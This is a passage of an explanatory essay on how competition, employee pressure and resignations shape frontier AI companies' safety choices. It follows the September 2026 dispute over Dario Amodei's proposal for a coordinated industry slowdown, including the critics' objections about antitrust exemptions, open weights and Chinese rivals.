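AI companies depend on a small number of highly skilled people, who can refuse to work for a company they consider reckless. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and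 Jared Kaplan, who had cited similar competitive pressure in February when defending Anthropic's weaker promise.

Some employees have gone further and resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. He told Mills that AI companies still invite him to speak to their staff, who keep asking, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI threatened humanity. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all called for slower development.

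The resignation probably contributed to those statements, because it drew attention from Congress and the public. But Amodei gave other reasons, including the Hugging Face incident and signs that AI was speeding up its own development. A resignation is also easier to notice than pressure from employees who stay and argue.

Pressure from staff may widen the gap between companies as well as narrow it. If people who care about safety prefer to work for careful companies, those companies will find good safety work easier, and careless ones will have fewer employees who object. Coxon left the company that had the highest safety score, which suggests that a careful company may face more criticism from its staff because it hired people who take the dangers seriously. Each resignation also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. Competition for staff spreads good practices only if the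 people a careless company wants to hire are willing to turn it down.

### The dispute over a joint slowdown

If competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, companies might agree to slow down together. Amodei proposed a three-step plan for this on September 12, 2026. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are capable enough for researchers to study what can go wrong.

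*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how quickly others agreed. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman endorsed the idea that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed that evening. Altman added that development would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs.

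Meta and Nvidia had taken a different position over the summer. Il Foglio's *The new divide in the American AI sector* (2026) reported in July that both defended the free circulation of model weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic wanted governments to develop the means to slow AI down. In August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that it "seems inherently problematic" to claim that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). He also presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones (Nolan, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to companies of all kinds, so it has a commercial reason to want many developers.

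After Amodei's essay, other critics objected that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley think a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, wrote in response to the essay that a few "commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so Amodei had suggested that the US government exempt some cooperation. Altman replied that OpenAI could start its safety work without an exemption.

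In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly under the influence of the company that is winning. Olson notes similar doubts about the evaluators. Anthropic suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an evaluator, but critics point to its financial and personal ties to the company.

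The critics could be right about the companies' motives even if the danger is real. In the race example with a 60% risk of disaster, an agreement between two companies to be safe makes the public safer and also raises the companies' earnings from $4.8 billion to $6 billion a year. Outsiders therefore can't judge such a proposal by whether the companies profit from it. They have to ask who sets the standards, whether smaller rivals can meet them, and whether someone independent checks the results.

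The two camps don't match the division between safer and less safe providers. xAI's owner supported the slowdown although xAI ranks near the bottom of the Safety Index, while Meta ranks just below the leading three. Meta also says that safety matters, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will have the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models. The dispute is partly about business models, because a company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Mistral, another open-weight developer, told Axios that the Safety Index penalises its approach and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies.

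A slowdown limited to the leading US companies could make the market more divided in safety and less divided in capability. If they are eight months ahead of their Chinese competitors and halve their speed while those competitors continue as before, their lead shrinks by six months a year and disappears after 16 months. This could take longer if the competitors learn by imitating the leaders' models, because they would have less to imitate. Amodei acknowledges that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects overtake them.

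Governments could restrict the use of Chinese models to protect a slowdown, but Olson expects that many American businesses would resist losing cheap models they already use. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both companies partly met that challenge by delaying models, but neither has committed to keep waiting if its rivals don't. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current on December 2, two days after it announced its six-week delay.
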